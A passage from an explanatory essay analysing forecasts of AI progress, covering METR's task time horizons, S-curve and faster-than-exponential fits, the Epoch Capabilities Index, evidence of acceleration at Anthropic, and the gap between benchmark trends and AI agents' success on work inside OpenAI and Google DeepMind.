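| 131 days | 48-fold | 250 hours | 570 hours | 3,100 hours |
| 89 days | 290-fold | 1,600 hours | 3,500 hours | 19,000 hours |

With a 40-hour week, 129 hours is about three weeks of work, 570 hours is more than three months, and 3,500 hours is more than a year and a half. These forecasts are all exponential and differ only in how much past data the forecaster uses to estimate the rate. The uncertainty about Opus 4.6 matters just as much, since the top of its interval is more than 12 times the bottom.

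The prediction about month-long tasks is less sensitive to the doubling rate. If a working month is 160 hours, getting there from 12 hours takes 3.7 doublings. That would take until about April 2028 at the seven-month rate and June 2027 at the 131-day rate. Both dates fall within the five years that Kwa and colleagues allowed.

### How well METR can measure the best models

Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for five of those and relies on estimates for the rest. None of the tasks is longer than about 30 hours. To find a model's limit, METR needs tasks that the model can't do, and Opus 4.6 could do some of the hardest ones. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate for Opus 4.6, then 14.5 hours, to something like eight or 20.

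METR later lowered the estimate to 12 hours when it corrected a mistake in its calculation. The fitting procedure had penalized steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow and raised the 50% horizons of the strongest models. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) examines other choices that could reasonably have been made differently.

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
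|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 12 hours |
| Treat all tasks under 15 minutes as successes | 9 hours |
| Use only tasks that METR has kept private | 7.2 hours |
| Cap the length of every task at 8 hours | 10 to 11 hours |
| Correct for errors in human times | about 8 hours, but possibly anywhere from 5 to 12 |

Oddly, better results on short tasks would lower the horizon. The logistic curve assigns a strong model a nearly 100% chance of success on a task lasting a few seconds, so a few careless failures on such tasks make the whole curve shallower. A shallower curve falls more slowly and reaches 50% at a longer task length.

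Errors in human completion times also tend to inflate the longest horizons. METR finds that 80% of its estimated task lengths are within a factor of four of the true length, so the tasks with the longest recorded times probably include many whose lengths METR has overestimated.

These corrections overlap, so their combined effect is not the sum of their separate effects. If the true figure were 7.2 hours, the published estimate for Opus 4.6 would be too high by 0.74 doublings, or about three months of progress at the 131-day rate. An error of this size makes little difference to a forecast for 2030, but it could account for much of an apparent acceleration over a few months.

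In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks. Timing longer tasks is expensive because METR pays people at least $50 an hour to attempt them. One attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would leave their jobs for a month to take part.

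METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, no model in the original study succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of tasks AI can manage inside companies is growing much more slowly than METR's trend.

### Whether equal steps in task length are equally hard

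An increase in time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes covers the same distance on METR's logarithmic chart as an increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested whether the two steps are equally hard for an AI. They used METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate each task's difficulty from which models succeeded at it. They then fitted a flexible curve to show how difficulty increases with the time humans take to complete a task.

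Difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it barely rises. A small gain in ability can therefore raise a model's horizon from 4 minutes to 15, while raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours requires a much larger gain.

Nguyen and Fithian checked their statistical model by leaving out groups of tasks and predicting which AIs would succeed at them. Their model beat a version of METR's method on all 12 of their measures of accuracy. This is an out-of-sample test on new tasks, not a test of forecasts about future AI models. The estimates changed most for AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. METR's trend since 2023 starts in that range, so its doubling time depends partly on horizons that are weak evidence of ability.

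Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend itself. They found that METR's horizons, on a logarithmic scale, almost exactly match their own estimates of each model's general ability. METR assumes that a task's difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans need to complete it, which smooths out the flat stretch. In effect, the chart shows a steady rise in ability that METR has converted into hours at a fixed rate.

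That conversion is the weak point of any long forecast. Nobody has measured how difficulty rises beyond 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian warn that the curve could become flat or steep again. If tasks of 100 and 500 hours are almost equally hard for an AI, the horizon could quickly pass both with little gain in ability. The horizon could also stall while ability keeps improving at the same rate, if long projects need skills that shorter tasks don't test.

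### The S-curve of February 2026

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, the latest of them from November 2025:

horizon = ceiling / (1 + e^(−k × (release date − turning point)))

Before the turning point, the horizon gains more minutes each month than the month before, and afterwards it gains fewer. The best fit put the turning point at 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared. Ge and colleagues concluded that a plateau was at least as plausible as continued exponential growth, but they described this as an alternative worth considering, not a forecast. The conference version has a more strongly worded title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

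An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its turning point. METR originally estimated task lengths of 94 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025 and 138 minutes for GPT-5 in August, so if the fitted turning point falls between those releases, the ceiling is between about three and four and a half hours.

The main evidence for the S-curve is that it fits past data better than METR's exponential. Its average squared error is 27, compared with 340 for the exponential, or typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes. But Ge and colleagues measured errors in minutes, while METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons. Measuring in minutes makes the average depend almost entirely on the newest models. An error of 20% on a 173-minute horizon adds 80 to the average, while giving GPT-2 a horizon of 20 seconds instead of two adds less than 0.01. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is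 unfair for this reason, and because it tests each curve on the data used to fit it.

They also fitted a more flexible exponential model, which includes METR's curve as a special case and so could have matched it exactly. Its squared error was 2,875, more than eight times that of METR's curve. The extra error must come from the way they fitted the model, so these errors are weak evidence about the shape of the trend.

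Kwa and colleagues also fitted an S-curve in 2025, but its turning point fell far in the future, which again shows how hard it is to estimate an S-curve's ceiling from its early part.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a reason for a slowdown. They divided a model's ability into what it can do without reasoning and what it gains from training to reason step by step:

horizon = c × base × (1 + m × reasoning)

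Here c and m are constants, and base and reasoning each follow an S-curve. Base ability grew quickly until larger training runs became too expensive, and reasoning then became the main source of growth. The fitted turning points are November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, growth looked exponential because reasoning began to improve as gains in base ability slowed, and it will continue only if another breakthrough arrives in time.

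This argument is more useful than the simple S-curve because researchers can investigate whether reasoning is running out of room for improvement and what might replace it. But Ge and colleagues' mathematical proof covers a simpler case, in which several S-curves are multiplied together and the percentage growth rate can only fall. In METR's data, that rate rises. The full model allows a rise when reasoning arrives, but with only 15 models to fit, many different pairs of S-curves could match the data.

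A chart reproduced by Astral Codex Ten shows that the next model released after the analysis landed above the simple S-curve. Before the paper appeared, METR had already published a result above the probable ceiling, a December 2025 estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, although the interval was wide enough to include the S-curve. Opus 4.6 then reached 12 hours. METR's revised tasks had raised GPT-5's estimate by 55%, but raising the ceiling by the same percentage still gives at most seven hours.

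Opus 4.6 was also well above the seven-month exponential. Extending a seven-month doubling time from the last model in the paper's data gives less than four hours for February 2026. Opus 4.6's result therefore counts against an early plateau, but it doesn't confirm METR's original trend.

The two-component model gives about the same forecasts as METR's exponential until July 2026, so only later results can show whether the plateau it predicts has arrived. METR's update of November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, which is evidence against a general plateau. AI models did worse when the work required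 judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the results useful.

### How long an unexplained trend should last

Alexander's alternative to guessing the turning point is Lindy's law, the rule that a trend lasts about as long again as it already has. His 22% chance that the seven-year-old AI trend will end within two years comes from assuming that we are observing the trend at a random moment in its life:

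1. Let f be the fraction of the trend's life that has passed. Its total life is then 7/f years.
2. The trend ends within two years if its total life is less than nine years, which means that f is greater than 7/9.
3. If every value of f between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the chance of this is 1 − 7/9 = 2/9, or 22%.

Alexander illustrates the idea with a geyser. A passer-by who learns that it last erupted 100,000 years ago should not expect an eruption in the next hour, because arriving just before one would be an extraordinary coincidence. If it last erupted ten minutes ago, an eruption within the hour is quite likely.

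Unlike the passer-by, researchers didn't start studying AI trends at a random time. METR began measuring task lengths because models had become good enough to attempt the tasks, and once a trend has become expensive or alarming, people ask whether it will end. This removes the reason for treating every value of f as equally likely, though it is unclear whether the probability of an early end is above or below 22%.

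The result also depends on whether "about as long again" refers to the mean or the median. Alexander writes that the trend should continue for another seven years on average, but in the formula behind his 22%, seven years is the median, and the mean is infinite because a few trends last extremely long. A version of the rule with a mean of seven more years gives the trend a (7/9)² ≈ 60% chance of lasting two more years, and so a 40% chance of ending within that time.

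The estimate also depends on which trend forecasters choose. The faster growth that METR measures from 2023 was three years old in 2026, so Alexander's rule gives it a 2/5, or 40%, chance of ending within two years. For growth since 2024, the chance is 50%. The rule estimates the time until a trend changes shape, which includes speeding up, and the seven-month trend may already have ended that way.

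The rule is still a useful check on anyone who predicts an immediate slowdown without giving a reason. But forecasters have evidence about data centres, spending and algorithms, so they should treat 22% as a starting point and adjust it.

### The faster-than-exponential curve in AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a scenario of rapid AI progress that Daniel Kokotajlo, Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025. One of the models behind its dates extrapolated METR's time horizons. In one version of that model, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

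In June 2025 titotal, a pseudonymous physicist, published a long critique of this curve. If the first doubling takes D days, the total time for all the doublings is finite:

D × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ...) = D / (1 − 0.9) = 10D

With D = 131 days, the horizon becomes infinite in 3.6 years. Von Foerster's population formula also reaches infinity in a finite time, but its doublings speed up faster, each taking about half as long as the one before.

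One of titotal's objections was that the starting horizon hardly affects the forecast on this curve. Suppose a model needs a horizon of 2,000 hours, roughly a working year. Starting from 12 hours, it gets there in 1.9 years. Starting from 12 seconds, a horizon 3,600 times shorter, it takes 3.1 years. The delay is only 14 months, but it would be more than four years with a constant doubling time of 131 days. The forecast therefore depends mostly on its assumptions rather than on the measured horizon.

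The most important assumption is that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If each takes 5% less, the horizon becomes infinite after 7.2 years, and if each takes 15% less, after 2.4 years. METR's data are too noisy to distinguish between these values. Jonas Moss, whose reanalysis Nguyen and Fithian cite, concluded that the data cannot even distinguish between different shapes of curve.

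The forecasters corrected some errors that titotal had found but still defended the possibility of faster-than-exponential growth. They argued that an AI able to do any task a person can, of any length, has no finite time horizon, so if such an AI ever exists, the horizon must at some point have grown faster than any exponential. They also expected later doublings to be easier, because someone who can manage a project lasting months needs few new skills to manage a longer one.

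The first argument is a good answer to the complaint that infinity is absurd. An infinite population is impossible, but an infinite time horizon only means that the chance of success stays above 50% however long the task is. The argument doesn't show when growth will speed up, or that each doubling will be shorter than the last by the same percentage. The second argument is about how difficulty increases with task length, which Nguyen and Fithian measured. They found one flat stretch, between 2 and 30 minutes, but the argument depends on there being another among tasks that take months.

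Early results were below the published curve. In the LessWrong thread on GPT-5, a commenter noted that the curve gave an 80% horizon of four hours for the end of 2025, while GPT-5's was 25 minutes. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 in February 2026 was a little over an hour. Other reasonable ways of fitting the data would at most double that figure, still leaving it below the curve. This counts against the curve's dates more than its shape, because a curve with the same shape and a later start would also have been lower in 2025.

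## The Epoch Capabilities Index and the question of a return to trend

METR's chart relies on one collection of software tasks, few of which are hard enough to challenge the newest models. The research group Epoch AI instead combines dozens of benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index has risen almost twice as fast since early 2024 as before, and forecasters have had to decide whether that pace will last.

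### Putting models and tests on one scale

Developers run each model on only some benchmarks, and a benchmark stops being informative once the best models get nearly everything right. A plain average of scores would therefore depend on which tests a model happened to take. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the ECI, which estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together:

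score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (ability − difficulty)))

The score is the fraction of questions a model gets right, and s measures how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with ability. When a model's ability equals the benchmark's difficulty, it scores 50%. METR uses the same kind of curve but measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to complete it, while Ho and colleagues infer difficulty from the models' scores.

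The estimated abilities are 1.60 for GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and an s of 3, the formula predicts scores of 23% for GPT-4 and 88% for GPT-5. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 0 and the same s, both would score over 99%, so the test could not show which was better.

A computer adjusts the abilities, difficulties and slopes until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the actual ones. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. If two models have no test in common, the method compares them through other models that share tests with each. The scale needs a fixed point, because adding the same amount to every ability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI's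 published index uses larger numbers, with GPT-5 at 150, and one unit on the paper's scale equals about 24 points on the index.

The formula uses neither release dates nor training compute, so the method does not build in a steady rise. No one chooses weights, as the Millennium Project's experts do for the State of the Future Index, but the choice of benchmarks has a similar effect. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark in two would roughly double its influence without adding information, and that their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

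A single number also hides differences in what models are good at. Anthropic's Claude models do better than the formula predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and several do worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tend to show the opposite pattern.

### A forecast for October 2028

Ho and colleagues found that the ability of the best models had risen by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. They extended this trend by three years. To make the result easier to interpret, they fitted a formula to some of the models that METR had measured and checked it on the rest:

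time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × ability − 4.58)

Their "naive forecast" was a time horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

The forecast appears to use weeks of 168 hours, not working weeks. Three years of growth at 0.45 units a year would raise ability from GPT-5's 2.65 to 4.0, which the formula converts to 440 hours. That equals 2.6 weeks, the lower end of the interval, only if a week has 168 hours, and the upper end follows the same pattern. METR's horizons measure human working time, so in 40-hour weeks the interval runs from 11 to 125 weeks and the central forecast becomes 71 weeks. The central forecast also looks too high, because the stated growth rate of 0.55 units a year would give 1,330 hours, or 33 working weeks, after the same three years.

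The interval covers uncertainty about the growth rate but not about the conversion, which extrapolates far beyond METR's longest tasks of about 30 hours. It also doesn't allow for a change in the trend. Ho and colleagues separately discuss the possibilities that growth in computing power might slow or that AI might speed up AI research.

A test on past data fitted the trend up to September 2024 and slightly underestimated progress over the following year. The cutoff was a deliberately hard case, since reasoning models were about to appear. The forecast has also held up over a short period, though it may be low. It implies a time horizon of about six hours for February 2026, half of METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 but within METR's 95% interval.

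### How much dozens of benchmarks add

A forecast from dozens of benchmarks seems safer than one from a single test. It would be much safer if the benchmarks' errors were independent. Suppose that n indicators have errors of equal size, and that the errors of any two have correlation r. Averaging them then reduces the error as much as averaging this many independent indicators would:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

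Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* counts 37 benchmarks in the ECI. With a correlation of 0.8 between benchmarks, the effective number of independent benchmarks is 37 / (1 + 36 × 0.8) = 37 / 29.8, or about 1.2.

| Correlation between errors | Effective number of 37 benchmarks | Reduction in typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37 | 84% |
| 0.2 | 4.5 | 53% |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 28% |
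| 0.8 | 1.2 | 10% |

More benchmarks of the same kind would hardly help. With a correlation of 0.8, even a thousand of them would provide only as much information as 1.25 independent ones.

The 0.8 is an assumption, because nobody has measured the correlation between errors in forecasts of these benchmarks. There are good reasons to expect a high value. The same few developers produce most of the leading models, use similar training methods and depend on the same supply of chips. If a chip shortage slowed training in 2027, scores would probably rise more slowly on nearly every benchmark, and averaging cannot remove an error that all the benchmarks share. Ho and colleagues also cite an analysis in which just two underlying factors explain most of the variation in benchmark scores, the first of which is roughly what their index measures.

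This strong relationship between benchmarks makes a single number a meaningful measure of current ability. Faulty or leaked questions on one test also matter less when there are dozens of others. If many benchmarks rise together, the rise is unlikely to come from a quirk of one test. But their agreement does not show that the cause of the rise will last, or that abilities outside the tests are improving. A forecast from the ECI should therefore have only a slightly narrower range than one from a single good benchmark.

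### Testing whether progress sped up

When Ho and colleagues allowed the trend to bend once, the best-fitting bend was in April 2024. Ability rose by 0.352 units a year before then and by 0.689 afterwards, 1.95 times as fast. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the ECI's growth rate rose by a similar amount, 90%, and that METR's time horizons grew 40% faster from October 2024.

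A bend in a short, noisy series can appear by chance. Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data and found that it usually detected a doubling of the growth rate within two or three months. But it falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of the simulations that had none. If a quarter of all periods contained a real acceleration and the method detected every one, more than half of its detections would still be false.

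In April 2026, Epoch AI published a more careful test, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*. It used four measures of ability:

- the ECI
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a test of unusual machine-learning problems

Epoch AI compared eight curves on each measure, where t is time and the other letters are constants.

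| Curve | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | Constant progress |
| Reasoning split | two separate straight lines | Reasoning models have their own level and rate |
| Bent line | one line, with at most one bend | The rate may change once |
| Log-augmented | a + t(b + c ln t) | Slow acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | a + b(t + d)^p, with p above 1 | Acceleration set by p |
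| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Progress grows by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(d − t) | Ability becomes infinite at time d |

Because the time horizons were already logarithms, the curves that bend upwards on that measure mean growth faster than exponential.

The researchers fitted each curve to only the earliest data, used it to predict the later values, then added one more observation and repeated this. They compared the curves mainly by their prediction errors over the following six months. They prepared the data in four ways, partly because developers who release models more often could otherwise appear to make faster progress. The main conclusions were the same each time.

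Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, and fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models predicted them best overall. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted individual measures almost as well, so the study could not determine a precise growth rate or whether progress was still speeding up.

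WeirdML was the exception, because a single straight line predicted its scores best. The benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused on training models for such conditions. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so its analysis could easily have missed a change in the trend.

The three measures that show acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers. This makes those subjects well suited to reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding successful attempts. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. Both the ECI and the mathematics index also include FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems, so the three measures are not fully independent evidence of acceleration.

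The study is still much better evidence than a close fit to past data, because it tested every curve out of sample. But the eight curves were chosen after the acceleration had become visible. A forecaster in early 2024 would have had no reason to draw a separate line for reasoning models.

### What a return to trend would mean

After a period of fast progress, a quantity might fall back to its old trend line, or keep the extra gains and return to its old growth rate. Technology costs mostly follow the second pattern. AI forecasters also have to consider that the faster growth might continue. The table uses Ho and colleagues' growth rates and their time-horizon formula, and takes GPT-5's ability as the starting level in October 2025.

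| Assumption | Ability in October 2028 | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Return to the line from before April 2024 | 3.20 | 23 hours |
| Keep the lead, grow at the earlier rate | 3.71 | 150 hours |
| Grow at 0.55 units a year, as in the naive forecast | 4.30 | 1,330 hours |
| Keep growing at the rate since April 2024 | 4.72 | 6,200 hours |

The highest forecast is about 270 times the lowest. The naive forecast uses a rate of 0.55, which is close to the midpoint of the slow and fast rates.

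A return to the old trend line already looks very unlikely. On that line, the best models would have had a time horizon of about 44 minutes in February 2026, but METR estimated 12 hours. That estimate is little help in judging whether growth will slow, because by then the slower rate would have given a horizon of about five hours and the faster rate about seven, a small difference compared with METR's margin of error.

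The main argument for a slowdown is that reinforcement learning provided a one-off gain. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's January 2026 revision, predicted slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of compute spending. One of its projections had the doubling time returning to seven months by the end of 2026. In a forum comment, Popst similarly argued that developers were expanding methods that are expensive to scale, starting from very low levels.

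Suppose reinforcement learning uses 1% of a developer's training compute. Total training compute grows 3.6-fold a year, while compute for reinforcement learning grows 36-fold a year. Reinforcement learning's share rises to 10% after one year and 100% after two. From then on, its compute can grow no faster than the total, so the extra progress that came from its rising share stops.

This is a sound reason to expect slower growth at some point, but models would keep what they had already gained. It therefore supports the second row of the table, not the first. It also holds only if no new source of progress takes over. To estimate when growth will slow, forecasters would need to know how much compute each developer uses for reinforcement learning, and developers publish little about this.

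In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd says that in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend would continue or revert to the mean, so he often forecast a value halfway between the two. AI stayed on the faster trend, and many of his forecasts were too low.

Taking the midpoint between the two trends limits the largest possible error, which is reasonable when both seem equally likely, but it is misleading about the future. The midpoint between the second and fourth rows of the table, on a logarithmic scale, is a horizon of about 960 hours. A forecaster who thought one of the two trends would hold would expect a horizon near either 150 or 6,200 hours, and could give a probability for each.

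Todd also says that he misjudged the size of gains in benchmark scores. He now treats a rise from 2% to 4% as equivalent to a rise from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%. This is roughly consistent with the ECI's formula. On a benchmark with an s of 1, going from 2% to 4% takes 0.71 units of ability and going from 10% to 20% takes 0.81, but going from 10% to 12% takes only 0.20.

The question came up again in spring 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. On Anthropic's version of the index, the model represented about six months of progress in two, but outside estimates put it on trend on Epoch AI's scale. Todd thought the jump was most likely a fluke or the result of an unusually large training run, which would bring future progress forward without raising the long-run rate. *Over eight months of progress in two* also considered whether extra compute had made the jump temporary,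 but its guess at the compute used, about 10^27 operations, was roughly what the long-run trend implied.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

Several more models soon followed, though not all were released to the public. METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees from 12 August to 29 October 2026 for their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the data covered three unreleased models that finished training between July and October.

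METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the index. The notes page *Epoch AI* says this version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. On this index, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

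The comparison period began in March 2024, so almost all of it comes after the acceleration that Epoch AI found. Anthropic's models appear to have moved further from the older trend during this period rather than returning to it. Popst may still be right that reinforcement learning gave a one-off gain, but something else would then have more than replaced its contribution.

The size of the increase is much less certain than the 95% interval suggests. Lorica reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR explains this gap by suggesting that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier results, or that other developers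 may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

If the index understated Anthropic's earlier results, part of the apparent acceleration may come from a baseline that was too low. Todd had suggested in the spring that Anthropic might be catching up with its competitors on the ECI. A trailing company can improve quickly by adopting methods others have already found, as countries with expensive solar power do. Once it catches up, its rate of improvement should move towards the field's. This would be a genuine return to trend for one company, but it would not slow the progress of the most advanced models.

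METR lists possible errors, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German. One is that Anthropic's growth rate was unusually low before late 2025. METR adds that the index focuses on tasks with checkable answers. In the other direction, it warns that some growth rates have risen further in recent months and that the index has sometimes understated real-world effects.

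Outsiders cannot weigh these points properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would reveal commercial secrets and help other developers go faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Both reasons are plausible, but readers have to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

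### Extrapolating inputs instead of scores

METR had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising. AI research has diminishing returns and depends on growing amounts of compute, so the pace of progress would probably double only if some other input grew much faster. METR is confident that Anthropic's training compute did not start growing faster. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the company's use of AI in research, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

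METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for 80% of the speedup in Anthropic's progress, though outsiders cannot verify this. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as in the comparison period, AI assistance contributes about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and everything else contributes about 0.2. If only the gain from AI assistance lasted, progress would still be about 1.7 times as fast.

Reports from Anthropic's staff give the guess some support, but they are hard to interpret. Staff who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. In the spring, Todd had noted that people tend to overestimate such gains. He also noted that research needs compute as well as labour, so a large rise in productivity produces a much smaller rise in the pace of progress. He estimated at the time that AI was making progress about 1.2 times as fast. A growth rate estimated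 before these tools became useful may no longer apply.

If scores rose faster because developers used more compute, more staff or more AI labour, the relationship between inputs and ability may not have changed, and the forecast depends on how long those inputs can keep growing. Ho and colleagues estimate that if training compute stopped growing, better algorithms would still raise ability by about 0.3 units a year (range 0.1 to 0.5), slightly slower than progress before April 2024. The estimate may be too optimistic, since many algorithmic improvements have depended on larger training runs.

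Unlike chips or staff, AI labour increases as AI improves, as in Davidson's model. If this feedback is strong, a straight line through recent scores will be too low, as the old line was after 2024. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress in the following 12 months. But its view of individual bottlenecks changed several times as it received more data, so this finding is a weak basis for a longer forecast.

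Some forecasters changed their forecasts substantially after METR's report. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, had expected an AI better than any human AI researcher in about 2030 and now expects one in 2027, according to the blog thezvi. He cited other evidence too, but the report was the largest single influence on his group.

Forecast dates for milestones are very sensitive to the estimated acceleration. A milestone that needs five more years of progress at the rate before October 2025 would arrive in 4.5 years if progress is now 1.1 times as fast, 3.6 years at 1.4 times, 2.6 years at 1.9 times and 1.7 years at 2.9 times. All four speedups come from METR's analyses of the benchmarks, and even the 4.5-year forecast depends on progress not falling below its earlier rate.

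## Task length on benchmarks and in work inside AI companies

METR and Epoch AI measure AI models mainly on tasks with clear right and wrong answers. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published figures on how well AI agents do the work the companies' staff give them. The tasks agents can do reliably in this setting are much shorter than the benchmark trends imply.

### What the companies measured

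In *Research acceleration* (2026), a post of 6 September, OpenAI analysed its researchers' requests to coding agents from January to July. An AI classifier judged whether the agent succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would need. It left out tasks with an uncertain outcome, and any data point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Tasks with a clear outcome are probably easier for agents than the rest, so the success rates may be too high for research work as a whole.

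Success rates generally rose over the period, but people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. In the same post, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Agents could meet this goal and still fail at most such tasks when they work alone.

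OpenAI's November update, also called *Research acceleration*, estimates how often agents completed tasks on their own.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

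Google DeepMind concluded in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), its October safety report on the Argon model, that AI had not significantly accelerated the company's research from end to end, although agents were automating some parts. According to the Russian article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), the share of code changes that staff delegated entirely to agents rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September. Google also published success rates by task length, but only for one period, so they can't be used to calculate a growth rate.

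### Naam's comparison with the benchmark trend

In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), Naam uses these figures to argue that the best-known charts badly overstate what AI can do at work. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools.

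Naam estimates benchmark time horizons using a rule of thumb that a model's 80% time horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. This gives horizons of roughly six hours, 41 times Google's figure, and nine hours, 33 times OpenAI's. Both horizons are extrapolations. The longest 80% horizon he cites from METR's own chart, for Claude Mythos Preview, is four hours, only 15 times OpenAI's figure.

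Some gap was to be expected. Transformer notes that METR itself lists ways its tasks differ from real work. A computer can score every task, none involves other agents, and very few heavily penalize a single mistake.

Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend or *AI 2027* predicted. OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check of this claim. The table below shows the results of fitting METR's logistic curve to the two task groups, assuming every task had the middle length of its group (2.8 or 5.7 hours).

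| Success rate | Horizon, March | Horizon, October | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 80% horizon barely grew, as Naam says, but the 50% horizon doubled about as fast as in METR's trend. Agents' success rate rose a lot on long tasks, while the curve of success rate against task length became shallower, which implies that agents still often fail at short tasks.

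The 80% result is fragile because it lies far outside the range of two to eight hours. If agents had succeeded at 33% of the longest tasks in October instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes and its doubling time would be seven and a half months. The 50% horizon would hardly change.

### How much the replies explain

One reply is that researchers sometimes ask agents to do things that no one could do, whereas people have completed most of METR's tasks. Such requests shorten the 80% horizon more than the 50% horizon. If 10% of requests are impossible, an agent must succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. On a curve as shallow as October's, these impossible requests make the measured 80% horizon 2.9 times shorter and the 50% horizon 1.4 times shorter. If more than 20% of requests are impossible, no agent can reach 80% at any length.

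Naam's adjustment is meant to correct for this, and he reports that the remaining uncertainty does not change his overall conclusions much. Some of these failures are also real failures rather than measurement errors. A good colleague would ask what an ambiguous request meant, so an agent that guesses wrong has failed at part of the job.

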